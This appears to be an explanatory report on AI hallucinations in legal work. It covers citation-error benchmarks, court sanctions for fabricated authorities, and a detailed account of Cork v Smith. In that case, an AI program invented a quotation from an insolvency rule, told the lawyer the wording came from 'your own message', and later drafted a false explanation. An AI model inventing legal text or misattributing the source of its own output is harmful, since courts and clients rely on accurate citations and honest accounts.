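In one of the original study's tasks, models stated the main holding of a case, and the study labelled their answers by whether two attempts from the same model agreed. Liu and colleagues later compared 300 of these answers with the actual decisions. The original labels had passed 115 of them, but only 42 of the 300 were right, so at least 73 answers were consistent but wrong. Asking a chatbot the same question twice can expose a guess, but getting the same answer both times does not prove that it is correct.

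Liu and colleagues also tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They compared eight generations of ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, each of which had been the default for free users. They started with real court filings that contained fabricated citations and wrote 92 prompts that might have produced those filings. In one prompt, the user asks for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation, sets out the facts and tells the model to cite relevant cases.

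The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers checked in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a commercial one. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reporter reference. They did not count real cases cited for points they don't support, so the rates are a lower bound on all errors.

Early GPT-3.5 models had a rate of around 25%. The rate fell to 1.23% in the mid-2024 GPT-4o models but rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is unlikely to be due to chance.

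One reason for the rise could be that later models cite less familiar cases and put more citations in each document. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 was a landmark that other decisions had cited over 500 times. The lowest median was 105, for one of the GPT-4o models. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o cited the least familiar cases but had the lowest error rates.

The chance that a brief contains a hallucinated case grows with the number of citations. If errors were independent, a brief with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one hallucinated case at GPT-4o's best rate, and about a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower the share of affected briefs. GPT-5.1 is more than a year old, so its rate should not be taken as the rate for the models that lawyers use now.

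*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) reports much worse results, though on a different task. The researchers gave 21 models, without search, legal questions based on 1,000 American court opinions and asked them to name the authorities the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100. Giving the models some of the authorities and asking for the rest did not help, and no model scored above 7 on either task.

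These scores show that models cannot reconstruct a court's citations from a description of the dispute, not that 93% of the citations were fabricated. A court usually has many decisions it could cite for the same point, and a model lost marks for naming a real and relevant case that the court had not used. The answers were also limited to 400 tokens, which leaves little room for a long list.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often low-scoring answers still named a specific case or citation, which they call the "Misleading Answer Rate". It was over 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5 mini. These high rates show that the models rarely declined to answer questions they could not answer well. They are not fabrication rates either, because the named case may well exist.

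### Why the figures differ

Four of these tests produced error rates that can stand side by side, provided that the definitions stay attached to them.

| Material | What counted as an error | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai statutes | The law or section does not exist | 0% | 53.0% |
| Colombian rules | The rule does not exist or does not support the claim | 9.7% | 76.9% |
| Quotations from Canadian statutes, two small models only | The words cannot be traced to the statute | 83.2% | 96.7% |
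| US court decisions | The case does not exist or its name does not match the reference | 1.23% | about 25% |

The definition of an error can change the result more than any other factor. In the Colombian data, the error rate for the same 5,140 citations is 1.6% if only non-existent rules count as errors and 46.8% if wrong rules count too. A vendor and a critic could both quote this study accurately and give very different error rates.

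Model strength is the next largest factor, and the easiest to see, because each test used the same questions for all its models. On Thai law, the rate of invention ranged from zero to more than half, depending on the model. This matters for firms that run open-weight models on their own computers to protect client data, because the smaller models that are cheapest to run this way had some of the highest rates. A professional who uses a branded legal assistant may also not know which model it uses.

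The effect of jurisdiction is harder to isolate, because no two of these tests used the same questions or the same set of models. The Chinese test offers some evidence of an effect, since the four models from Chinese companies took the top four places for identifying articles of Chinese statutes, well ahead of OpenAI's models of the time. Their developers may have trained them on more Chinese legal text. But the strongest models of late 2026 do well on Thai law even though they were not developed in Thailand, so broad training can apparently make up for much of a shortage of local legal text.

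The last factor is whether the task forces an answer. The Colombian instructions required a legal source, and *LegalCiteBench* told models to list citations directly. Naboulsi's experiments showed that asking for citations can itself increase fabrication. Chen and colleagues instead used instructions that encouraged models to admit uncertainty. The models gave fewer confident fabrications, but their citations were not correct any more often. A falling error rate may therefore mean only that a model is answering less often.

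Refusals can distort results in the other direction. In the Chinese test, OpenAI's o1 ranked last for identifying articles partly because it often said it could not answer. For someone about to sign a document, a refusal is much better than a false article number, but both lower the accuracy score equally.

### The main error in strong and weak models

When strong models get statutes wrong, the main error is now probably citing a real rule for the wrong point. On Thai law, the best models almost never cited a section that does not exist, but their citations often differed from the court's. In Colombia, 9.7% of GPT-5.4's citations were wrong or invented. Only 1.6% of citations across all the models were invented, and these were concentrated in the weakest models, so most of GPT-5.4's errors must have been real rules cited for the wrong point. Strong models probably also quote statutes inexactly,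 judging by the German recitation scores.

This conclusion combines tests of different models. These studies did not directly measure misattribution in Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, whose rates could be well below GPT-5.4's. The conclusion also may not extend to court decisions, where the newest model in the ChatGPT experiment was GPT-5.1, or to technical standards, which none of these tests covered. Good results on freely published statutes are weak evidence of accuracy on building codes or ASTM specifications, whose text may not be in a model's training data.

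Weak models make the same mistakes, and they still invent authorities. On Thai law, most of their inventions were entire laws, and the two small models in the Canadian test made up most of their quotations. But weak models can miscite real rules more often than they invent them. In Colombia, about 72% of Nemotron 49B's citations were to real rules that did not support the claim, and 4.9% were to rules that do not exist.

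Because of this difference, looking up the name of the law would expose most of the inventions in the Thai test, where the law itself was missing, but almost none of the errors in the strongest models' citations. Those errors are more likely to show only when a reviewer reads the provision.

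## How an invented insolvency rule reached the High Court in 2026

On 30 March 2026 the UK law firm Pinsent Masons sent the High Court in London a letter that cited a real insolvency rule number but quoted an invented power under it. Three solicitors had handled the letter, and apparently none of them had looked up the rule. The record of *Cork v Smith* is unusually full because the firm gave the court 59 pages of a junior lawyer's chats with its AI program, and the judge, Mullen, quoted them at length in the judgment.

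The junior lawyer, whom the judgment calls "Lawyer A", had qualified fairly recently and shared the day-to-day work with a senior associate, under a partner with more than 25 years' experience. The firm was piloting the AI program.

### The question about release

When an insolvency practitioner retires or changes firms, someone has to take over the open cases. The court can move them all at once with a "block transfer order", and Rule 12.37 sets out who may apply for one and what they may ask for. These applications are usually unopposed, and judges fit them in among other paperwork, normally without a hearing.

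The firm's draft order also asked the court to grant the outgoing practitioner his "release", which would free him from liability for how he had run the cases. The Insolvency Act 1986 lets the court decide the timing of release in an administration, where a practitioner takes control of a company and tries to rescue the business. But in a voluntary liquidation, where the practitioner winds the company up, section 173 of the Act leaves the timing to the Secretary of State, a government minister, if the court removes the liquidator. On 20 March the court office therefore asked the firm what power the court had to release a liquidator.

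The firm could have given an arguable answer based on Rule 12.37(1)(e), which allows an applicant to ask for any other order that is "necessary or expedient" in connection with the transfer. The senior associate had also known courts to grant release before. Mullen doubted that this paragraph gives the court any new power, but heard no argument on the point and left it undecided. The firm's letter instead claimed that Rule 12.37(5) contained an express power.

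The real paragraph (5), on who may apply to replace an administrator, does not mention release. The official text of *The Insolvency (England and Wales) Rules 2016* marks amendments in paragraphs (2) and (3) but none in paragraph (5), so the quotation is unlikely to have come from an outdated version.

### The first chat

Lawyer A put the court's question to the AI program the same day. An early answer misidentified Rule 12.39, which is about inspecting court files, as the block transfer rule and treated its supposed power to make "consequential directions" as covering release. Lawyer A then asked about Rule 12.37, the real rule named on the application. The program added a paragraph number and a power, answering that paragraph (5) expressly provided for the release of the outgoing office-holder.

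Lawyer A also asked the program what sections 173 and 174 of the Act provided. It described section 173 as covering compulsory liquidation, when it covers voluntary liquidation. It also reversed the crucial point by saying that the court decides when a liquidator it has removed obtains release. That would have largely answered the court's question. The program then contradicted itself by recommending a concession that neither section contained an express power, which a careful reader could have noticed without opening the Act.

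Next, Lawyer A asked for the exact words of Rule 12.37(5). The program produced a complete provision in the style of the real rules, with two lettered parts, the first being "the release of the outgoing officeholder". The output also included a warning that the wording might not be precise and that Lawyer A should check it on legislation.gov.uk before relying on it in court.

Lawyer A emailed the text to the senior associate that day without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once searched the Act for such a power and found none. She assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed, and asked for a letter to the court based on the text.

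### The afternoon of 30 March

Ten days later, Lawyer A had the program draft the letter, which put the invented text in quotation marks. Lawyer A sent it to both supervisors shortly after noon. The partner replied at 1.10pm that the documents looked "good to go". He later told the court that he had taken the text at face value. The senior associate approved the letter at 2.10pm after a cursory review, because the partner had already checked it.

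At 2.27pm, after receiving both approvals, Lawyer A asked the program again for the rule's exact wording. It repeated the invented text and strongly recommended checking it, since the whole argument depended on it. It also offered to search for the rule, and Lawyer A accepted. The search failed, and the program again recommended legislation.gov.uk or a commercial legal database.

When Lawyer A then asked where the quotation had come from, the program answered "your own message". Lawyer A had asked for the letter to mention the supposed power, but the program had invented the wording in the first place. This looks like the effect described earlier, in which an invention returns as context.

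Lawyer A replied that the text was more of a paraphrase of other provisions and asked whether to change the wording. The program recommended looking up the official text and quoting it. As an alternative, it suggested removing the quotation marks and presenting the text as a paraphrase. But its sample paraphrase still attributed the release power to Rule 12.37(5), so this option would have replaced a false quotation with a misattribution.

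According to the program's last message, at 2.42pm, the check would take only a few minutes. Lawyer A sent the letter for filing at 2.51pm. They had removed the quotation marks but left the text in italics after the words "provides as follows". They do not appear to have told either supervisor about the afternoon's exchanges.

### How the judge found the error

Judge Mullen read the letter after the Easter break and was surprised to find such a clear power in a familiar chapter of the rules. The judge looked up Rule 12.37(5) on legislation.gov.uk and in a practitioner's textbook, and found that its wording differed from the quotation. The judge then read the other rules in the chapter in case the firm had given the wrong number, and searched the entire 2016 rules for phrases from the quotation. None of them appeared.

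Nobody was contesting the application, so there was no opponent to point out the mistake. A judge who knew the chapter less well might have accepted the letter. Uncontested paperwork may therefore contain more fabricated authorities than court records suggest, since those records include only the ones somebody noticed.

### The second letter

On 14 April the court office asked the firm where the words came from and why it had claimed a power that the rule did not contain. Lawyer A went back to the AI program, and its first answer attributed the wording to Rule 12.37(8). That paragraph requires the applicant to supply a schedule of cases.

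Lawyer A then pasted the full official text of Rule 12.37 into the prompt, and the program correctly stated that the quoted wording did not appear in the rule and that the rule contained no express release power. It recommended admitting this to the court and withdrawing the claim.

The firm's reply did not do this plainly. Lawyer A told the program that they did not want to mislead the court, but also asked it to rely on paragraph (1)(e), remove an apology and explain why the first letter had mentioned paragraph (5). The program's explanation was that the firm had considered paragraph (5) relevant because the term "office-holder" covers liquidators as well as administrators. On the evidence before the court, nobody had considered this in March.

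Meanwhile, the senior associate asked Lawyer A where the wording had come from and whether it was a summary. Lawyer A confirmed that it was. The senior associate replied that the letter should explain this, apologise and describe the text as a summary conclusion drawn from "X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the chat with the placeholders still in it, and the program filled them in with provisions.

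Two of the program's replies contained the right concerns. One was that the explanation had to match how the firm had really arrived at the wording, and the other was that "provides as follows" presented the text as the rule itself. The next draft still included the claim that the firm had not intended a direct quotation, and that claim stayed in the letter sent to the court.

The senior associate checked the provisions cited in the second letter for accuracy but did not refer the letter to the partner. Checking citations could not have fixed the letter, because its main false statement was about the firm's own reasoning, which cannot be looked up in any registry.

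### Findings and open questions

Mullen found the second letter's explanation "impossible to accept" and ordered the firm to account for both letters. The two supervisors said under oath that they had not known about the AI use. The judge accepted that neither had meant to mislead the court, but found an apparent failure to supervise Lawyer A adequately.

The judge made no final findings of fact about any of the lawyers. There was no cross-examination, and the firm had not filed a statement from Lawyer A, although it offered to arrange one if the court wanted one. It is therefore unknown whether Lawyer A read Rule 12.37 before filing the first letter. It is more charitable to assume they did not, because someone who had read the rule could hardly have believed the letter.

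Whether Lawyer A was honest in the second letter is also unresolved. The judge thought the April chats might be read as an attempt to create a cover story. But Lawyer A may have been trying to get the program to explain its reasoning for the quotation, without realising there was none. The judge saw signs of carelessness rather than dishonesty, including the unedited pasting of the senior associate's messages.

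After weighing the factors set out in the 2025 *Ayinde* judgment, the judge publicly admonished the firm and both supervisors but did not pursue contempt proceedings against Lawyer A. The firm had already referred itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Lawyer A, whom the judgment does not name, identified themselves to the SRA. The firm agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. The clients obtained a slightly different block transfer order through new solicitors.

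The judge added that it might have been enough for the firm to pay the costs of the first letter if the second had given the true reason and a proper apology, which suggests that the lawyers' attempt to explain the invented rule harmed them more than the rule itself.

City AM's *Pinsent Masons is not the only City law firm* reported that the SRA was looking into the matter, but the regulator appears to have made no decision about the three lawyers by early December 2026. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice issued to the whole profession in August, cites the case and warns that supervisors may also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review. According to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse* (2026), the 42 reports arrived between July 2025 and July 2026 and included concerns about confidentiality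 as well as false citations.

The notice tells solicitors to make sure that "named case law authorities" are genuine and relevant, but oddly has no matching instruction for legislation, which is what the firm misquoted. The notice's general duties of competence and accountability still cover that mistake.

### Where a check would have stopped it

The lawyers had at least eight opportunities to catch the problem.

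| When | Who | Check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March, first suggestion | Lawyer A | Open Rule 12.39 and see that it concerns court files |
| 20 March, summary of section 173 | Lawyer A | Open section 173 and see that the Secretary of State decides |
| 20 March, request for exact words | Lawyer A | Open Rule 12.37(5) |
| 20 March, email with the quotation | Senior associate | Open Rule 12.37(5), or ask for the source |
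| 30 March, 1.10pm | Partner | Open Rule 12.37(5) |
| 30 March, 2.10pm | Senior associate | Open Rule 12.37(5) |
| 30 March, after the failed search | Lawyer A | Open Rule 12.37(5), or tell the supervisors about the warnings |
| 14 April, draft of the second letter | Senior associate | Ask to see the research, which was the chat itself |

At five of these points, someone could have caught the error by opening a single paragraph on a free website. But the five were not independent safeguards, because the senior associate relied on Lawyer A's research and then on the partner's approval, while the partner relied on the draft. A third supervisor might have achieved little unless specifically assigned to compare the quotation with the rule.

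### Whether automation bias explains it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Lawyer A's behaviour looks like an example if they never opened the rule.

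The supervisors made a different mistake: they trusted a qualified colleague, and neither knew that AI had written the text. Teaching them to distrust AI output would have helped only if someone had told them that the draft contained some, or if they had thought to ask.

Research on whether training or expertise protects people from following incorrect AI advice is fairly encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested this with easy identification tasks. The predicted rate of following the incorrect advice was 8.3% for cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 18.2% for the general public. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Evidence of bias was much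 weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, as they did in all four studies that found none.

*Man and machine* (2026) reviewed studies of judges who use risk-assessment tools, which estimate things like a defendant's chance of reoffending. It found no sign that judges rely too much on the tools, although the good studies cover only a few of them, mostly in the United States.

These results suggest that professionals don't simply defer to machines, but they may not apply to quotations. A judge can weigh a risk score against the facts of the case, but a lawyer can do little to test a plausible quotation from a rule without knowing the rule or looking it up. Even relevant knowledge doesn't guarantee that a false quotation will be caught. Mullen and the senior associate both had reason to doubt that the power existed. The judge's doubt led to a search, while the senior associate concluded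 that her own earlier search had missed something.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Regulators had published guidance on AI, and the firm's policy warned that output could be "entirely fabricated" and made users responsible for checking it. Lawyer A, a senior associate, nevertheless told the court that she had not known about AI hallucinations.

Experiments suggest that general warnings of this kind have little effect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to wrong answers from AI. In one experiment, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes were no less likely to take its diagnostic advice than students who didn't see it. In another, countermeasures made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of the specific false claims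 they read.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) provides much weaker evidence for the same point. Todkar showed short advisory texts to 52 people and found that the position of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much they said it influenced them. Some took disclaimers as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The program's warnings to Lawyer A had a similar tone, with phrases such as "I want to be candid with you", but without Lawyer A's evidence nobody can tell whether the tone affected Lawyer A.

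More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues report that users caught more errors when they were told where a system tends to fail. Users also relied less on wrong answers when they saw source citations or visible inconsistencies, but explanations without sources could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

The program's warnings were quite specific, naming the provision, the website and the risk that the court would check. But the program presented only the exact wording as uncertain and the substance as correct, when the power itself was invented. The warnings also appeared alongside confident legal analysis that cited no source. The program's offer to turn the quotation into a paraphrase then gave Lawyer A a way to respond without looking up the rule.

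Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism, verification and reliance. Lawyer A seems to have had some doubts, since they asked twice for the exact words and then for their source. But they put these questions to the program that had invented the text, and filed the letter anyway. A stronger warning might only have prompted them to ask the same program another question.

Encountering a fabrication may be a better way to learn to check citations. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India, and those who had already encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. This does not show that the encounter changed their habits, because students who check more will also find more fabrications, and the survey relied on self-reports.

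At 2.27pm, the transcript shows, the program suggested attaching a copy of the rule to the letter so that the judge would have it to hand. An easier remedy would be for firms to require an official copy of every provision they quote. The drafter would then have to open the text, and each supervisor could compare the words in seconds. None of the studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review tested such a requirement in a law firm, but it fits the review's explanation that source citations help by making checking easier.

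## Court sanctions for fabricated authorities

*Cork v Smith* ended in a public admonishment. Other courts have fined lawyers, suspended them from practice or dismissed their clients' claims. The starting point for studying these decisions as a group is Damien Charlotin's database, which he began in April 2025 after noticing while teaching that there was little data on hallucinations in legal work.

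### What the Charlotin database counts

Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, apart from some decisions he includes as a judgment call, and does not try to track every fake citation.

The database has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, analysed a download of the database and found 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, when the *ABA Journal* published Robert's (2026) profile of Charlotin, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

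As of October, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn (2025) looked up the firms behind 114 US cases involving such filings and found that 90% had 25 lawyers or fewer and half were solo practices. This does not show that small firms make the error more often, because small firms dominate the American profession and Pfefferkorn did not compare the figures with the number of filings each type of firm makes.

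None of these figures is a rate, because nobody knows how many court filings contain AI-generated text, and the database includes only errors that someone noticed and a judge then wrote about. In the case behind the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), for example, a brief cited two nonexistent cases, and the government's lawyers responded to it without pointing out either. Some entries record only a warning, and one lawsuit can produce two entries if the judge returns to the subject. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered".

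### Fabricated statutes and rules in the database

Charlotin's database tags each error by type of authority, with separate tags for case law and "legal norms", which include statutes and rules. Of the 50 newest entries in a version from the end of May 2026, 37 list fabricated case law and four list a fabricated legal norm. None of the 50 newest entries in the January version lists a fabricated legal norm.

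A rate of four in 100 would mean about 90 such entries in the whole database. Because the sample is so small, the real number could easily be as low as 25 or as high as 230, even if those two months were typical.

*Cork v Smith*, which involved three fabricated norms, is the only one of the four cases that involved a lawyer. In *Avery v. Beauzil*, a Florida appeals court barred a self-represented litigant from filing anything more without a lawyer. In *Kalonji v. State of Indiana*, an Indiana court admonished a litigant who had used a fabricated norm, a fabricated case and a false quotation. *Chen v. The Owners*, a Canadian tribunal case between a litigant and the owners of a shared building, involved a fabricated norm, and the entry records no sanction.

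The low share probably reflects what people notice as well as what models invent, since invented words under a real rule number raise less suspicion than a case nobody can find. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism did find nonexistent statutes when it searched published judgments, among at least 25 cases affected by AI problems in 2026. A longer-running UK tracker, described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases.

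### Seven decisions from 2023 to 2026

The best-known decisions show heavier penalties over time, though the trend is less steady than it first appears.

| Decision | False material | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, June 2023 | Seven nonexistent cases | $5,000 |
| *Ayinde*, June 2025 | Five nonexistent cases | Referral to the regulator |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, December 2025 and March 2026 | 15 nonexistent cases, eight false quotations | $110,204.38 and dismissal of the claims |
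| *Fletcher v. Experian*, February 2026 | 16 false quotations, five other misstatements | $2,500 |
| *United States v. Farris*, April 2026 | Three false quotations, two misdescribed cases | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case, referral for possible discipline |
| *LNU v. Blanche*, June 2026 | Two nonexistent cases, three false quotations, two misdescribed cases | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension |
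| Arleesha Wilson, Ohio, November 2026 | Four nonexistent cases, seven misdescribed ones | Indefinite suspension, partly for other misconduct |

The fake cases in *Mata* came from ChatGPT. One listed a real judge, Patrick Higginbotham, on the panel that had supposedly decided it (Elrod, 2026, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*). Judge Castel in Manhattan wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), and later courts have repeated the line. He based the $5,000 penalty on bad faith, finding that the two lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and made misleading statements to the court.

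Suspensions date back to at least November 2023, five months after *Mata*, when a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer named Crabill for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on probation. According to Vaquill, Crabill had discovered the problem before a hearing, kept quiet and then blamed an intern.

In *Ayinde*, two senior English judges considered the case of a barrister who had cited five nonexistent cases in a homelessness claim against a London council. She denied using AI, and they did not accept her explanation. They held that her conduct met the threshold for contempt of court, but chose not to start proceedings, partly because she was very junior and questions about her supervision remained unanswered. The same judgment also covered a solicitor who had relied on his client's AI-assisted research, in which 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist.

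The largest monetary sanctions came in *Couvrette*. Joanne Couvrette had sued her two brothers for $12 million and control of a family winery in Oregon, according to the ABA Journal's *Artificial Intelligence & Robotics*. Over five months, her lawyers filed three briefs containing the false citations. Magistrate Judge Clarke found that the plaintiffs' side had deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that rested on them, which he called a coverup. He struck the briefs and dismissed the claims with prejudice, so Couvrette cannot bring them again.

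The $110,204.38 consisted of a $15,500 fine and the opponents' legal fees, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026). Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that Clarke ordered the local lawyer, whose role was mainly procedural, to pay 15% of the fees because he had not taken a meaningful part in the case. The court described the conduct and the remedies as extreme, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), so the total is a poor guide to an ordinary case. The median amount among the 158 US lawyer entries with a dollar figure was $3,000.

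In *Fletcher*, the false citations appeared in an appeal against sanctions that a lower court had imposed on a lawyer for failing to investigate his client's claims. Heather Hersh, a lawyer at the same firm, signed the reply brief. One invented quotation attributed to the opposing party a concession it had not made. Hersh first told the Fifth Circuit that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges read the case summaries on the free sites she named and found none of the quotations there. She admitted to using AI only when they asked directly, and they did not believe her claim that she had used it just to organise her arguments. Two of the sources she listed, Casetext and vLex, are AI products, but the court did not determine which tool had produced the errors.

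Steven Howe, the lawyer in the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), had used CoCounsel, an AI program sold with the legal database Westlaw. The court's first clue that he had used it was the name of the file he submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results". A member of his staff had uploaded court documents to produce a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. According to the court, all the authorities he cited were real. But his client was challenging a sentencing increase for a leading role in a crime, and Howe claimed that an earlier decision had reversed such an increase when it had upheld one.

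Of these American decisions, *Farris* is also the most similar to *Cork v Smith*, because one of the invented quotations was supposedly from a rule. Howe's brief attributed a sentence about "mere presence or knowledge" to the official commentary on the US Sentencing Guidelines, which does not contain it.

In *LNU*, law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the briefs for a California immigration firm. Mike Singh Sethi signed them, and he and his colleague William Rounds told the court that they "do not normally vet citations" during review. When Rounds noticed two nonexistent cases before a hearing, Sethi blamed typing errors and asked the court to substitute real cases with similar names, but those cases did not support the argument. At the hearing, Rounds denied that anyone had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that it was possible. The court never identified the tool. The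 clients won their appeal.

The Ohio case brought the heaviest professional penalty of the seven, an indefinite suspension, but fake citations were only part of the reason. When a federal judge told Wilson to produce the four cases or explain why she could not, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them. At a later hearing she offered three different cases before admitting that she had used AI. The judge fined her $7,500. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that the disciplinary complaint covered five client matters, and that Wilson owed more than $647,000 in judgments, including $625,000 for malpractice over a roofing dispute. A lawyer who cited the same four fake cases but had an otherwise clean record would probably not have been suspended indefinitely.

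### Fabricated authorities in court orders

Judges can also repeat fabricated authorities. Charlotin tags *H.C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal from May 2026, with both "Lawyer" and "Judge". It involved a fabricated case and a misrepresented legal norm, and the appeals court reversed the judgment and sent the case back.

In October 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, told Senator Charles Grassley that their staff had used AI to draft orders the judges later withdrew. An intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT, and Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity. Mississippi's lawyers had complained that Wingate's order quoted words that do not appear in the state statute in dispute.

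A fabricated authority in a court order can do more harm than one in a brief, because the order binds the parties until somebody challenges it and other lawyers may cite it. The other side can answer a brief, but no opponent checks a judge's draft order before the judge signs it.

### Cases outside the United States and Britain

Courts elsewhere have tended to use ordinary civil procedure to sanction fabricated citations. In January 2026, an Israeli court in Nazareth refused to award legal costs to a winning party whose lawyer had cited a fabricated case. That same month, a Tel Aviv court dismissed a claim outright because a lawyer had cited another fabricated case. In Chile, a court in Concepción imposed a monetary sanction on a lawyer for the same error.

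Canada's Federal Court struck a self-represented immigrant's written argument from the record in May 2026 because it cited six fabricated cases. In another case that the database lists for the same day, the court ordered a litigant to pay 100 Canadian dollars. An Australian tribunal found four fabricated cases in a self-represented taxpayer's submissions in January, but the database lists no penalty.

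These examples are too few to rank countries by severity. Charlotin says his coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain, so the database may miss many decisions from other countries.

### What raises or lowers a penalty

Judges most often discuss what the lawyer did after the error came to light. The Fifth Circuit wrote that it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if Hersh had accepted responsibility. The Ninth Circuit tied the suspensions in *LNU* to the lawyers' repeated failure to be candid. *Ayinde* lists an immediate, full and truthful explanation among the factors a court should weigh, along with how the false material came before the court, what the lawyer did to limit the damage, and how much time and money others lost.

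According to the *LNU* order, a lawyer who discovers a hallucination should tell the court and the opposing side at once, describe the error accurately and disclose where it came from. Quietly substituting a real case is not enough. When Sethi did that in another appeal, in a notice that called two fabricated citations "errors", the judges treated it as further evidence against him.

Lawyers who are candid about their errors can still face serious consequences. Howe admitted everything in his first response and had no disciplinary record in 40 years. The Sixth Circuit credited both facts and did not fine him, but he lost his pay and his client, and the court sent its opinion to those who could discipline him. Hersh, whom the Fifth Circuit found evasive, paid $2,500. The courts had different concerns because Howe was a publicly funded lawyer for a criminal defendant, who now had to wait for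 new briefs.

Comparing published orders can't isolate the effect of candour on sanctions. Lawyers who confess early may never be the subject of a long opinion, and evasive lawyers often have more fake citations to explain. Judges' statements that honesty would have helped are better evidence, although they describe hypothetical penalties that the judges didn't have to decide.

Repeating the error after a warning makes matters worse. In 2025 a judicial officer sanctioned the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates after they filed a revised brief that still contained false material and did not disclose the use of AI. The officer called the second filing perhaps the most egregious part, in a decision reproduced in Advocate Magazine's *AI in the courts*. In a New York appeal, the defence added more fake cases after opposing counsel exposed six, and ended up with 23 fake citations, according to NYSBA's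 *Beyond the Mirage*.

Delegation is a weak defence. The *LNU* judges held that by signing the brief, Sethi attested that he had personally reviewed the authorities, whoever or whatever had drafted it. In April 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague who had filed fabricated citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes the ruling as rare. Firms can also be ordered to pay more than the individual lawyer. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) reports that a court in Chicago ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 and the law firm $49,500 over 14 misrepresented legal propositions.

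Courts can sanction lawyers for false quotations even when the cited cases are real. Charlotin lists an Alabama lawyer whose filing had four false quotations from ChatGPT but no fabricated cases. The federal court disqualified the lawyer from the case and barred them from practising before the court for six months.

Courts sometimes impose no penalty for an honest mistake. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a California judge declined to sanction a lawyer who had taken a nonexistent citation from Bloomberg Law, a professional research service, because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith. Some judges are also more lenient than others. In a bankruptcy dispute, two of three Seventh Circuit judges only reminded a creditor's lawyer to take care. The third, Judge Hamilton, complained of "an astonishing number of erroneous and even hallucinated citations" and would have imposed sanctions, according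 to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

### Whether sanctions deter

The simplest reading of the numbers is that sanctions have failed, because US entries kept rising even though every lawyer had ample opportunity to hear about *Mata*. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counts 11 entries in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 by late July.

But AI use also rose. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings grew faster than false citations, lawyers became more careful even as the total number of false citations rose. Detection has probably improved too, because judges now know what to look for and have software to help. Charlotin's citation checker found at least two hallucinations in a Kansas filing that the judge had only suspected.

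Penalties may also be less common than headlines suggest. By Langham's figures, about 19% of US entries for 2025 involved a monetary sanction (97 of 524), compared with about 9% for 2026 (58 of 668). Referrals for discipline fell from 11% to 3%. Lawyers made up roughly 40% of US entries in both years, so a change in who made the errors is unlikely to explain the fall. Timing must explain some of it, since many recent entries are orders in which a court asks a lawyer to explain, and these may yet lead to a penalty. Still, the largest sanctions have grown, even though the typical case has, if anything, become less likely to result in any sanction.

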